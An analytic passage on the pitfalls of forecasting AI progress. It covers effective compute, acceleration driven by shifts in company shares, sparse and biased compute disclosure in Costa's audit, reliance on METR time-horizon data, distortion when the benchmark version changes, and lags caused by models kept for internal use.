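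Faster algorithmic progress could also offset a slowdown in compute growth. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year while algorithmic progress rose from threefold to sixfold, effective compute would still grow 15-fold a year. A trend over time would remain accurate even though both of its causes had changed, while Whitfill and colleagues' main model would forecast a slowdown that didn't happen. Compute would still matter, because progress would have been much faster if compute growth hadn't slowed.

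A frontier trend can speed up even when no single company's trend does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025, and to an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The capability frontier can also speed up when a faster-improving developer takes the lead, which is another reason to look at companies separately before attributing an acceleration to AI-assisted research.

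### When developers stop publishing their compute

A forecaster who wants to test these explanations needs compute and capability figures for the same models. Only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, which covered the public record up to 12 August 2026, have both, and the gaps follow a clear pattern:

| Type of system | Number in sample | With a compute estimate | With a METR time horizon | With both |
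|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers know how much compute went into the open-weight systems in this sample, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but have no METR measurement of their time horizons. Most of the closed systems have a METR measurement but no compute estimate, and none of those from 2026 has a compute estimate. Costa chose the systems for the audit, so the proportions don't describe all AI models, but they do show how little data supports any public curve that relates training compute to time horizons.

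The missing compute figures are probably not random, because disclosure depends on the company, the date and whether the developer releases the model's parameters. A curve fitted to the models with known compute may therefore describe older or more open models and give a biased forecast for the newest closed ones. GPT-6 Astra, released after Costa's cutoff, now has an estimate, but Our World in Data reports that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

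Trends over time avoid this problem but rely on very few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa calculates that the record is equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources once the unequal shares are taken into account. If METR's tasks favour a certain kind of ability, all 52 measurements will share the error, and having many of them does not reduce it.

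Changing the test can also make the pace of AI progress appear to change. For seven systems measured on both versions of METR's task set, Costa found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Dividing METR's old doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024 by 1.206 gives 90 days, close to the 89 days METR reported with the new tasks. A forecaster who combined old and new measurements in one series would see progress speed up even if the models had improved at a constant rate.

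Seven systems are too few to measure this conversion well. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch or shrinkage in the scale would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, depending on the benchmark. Trend forecasts depend on running old models on new tests.

Release dates are becoming less informative as well. Mowshowitz notes that progress could look like a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace, if you consider only Anthropic's public models. Adding unreleased internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. If companies keep their strongest models for internal use, a trend based on public releases will lag behind what the companies can do.
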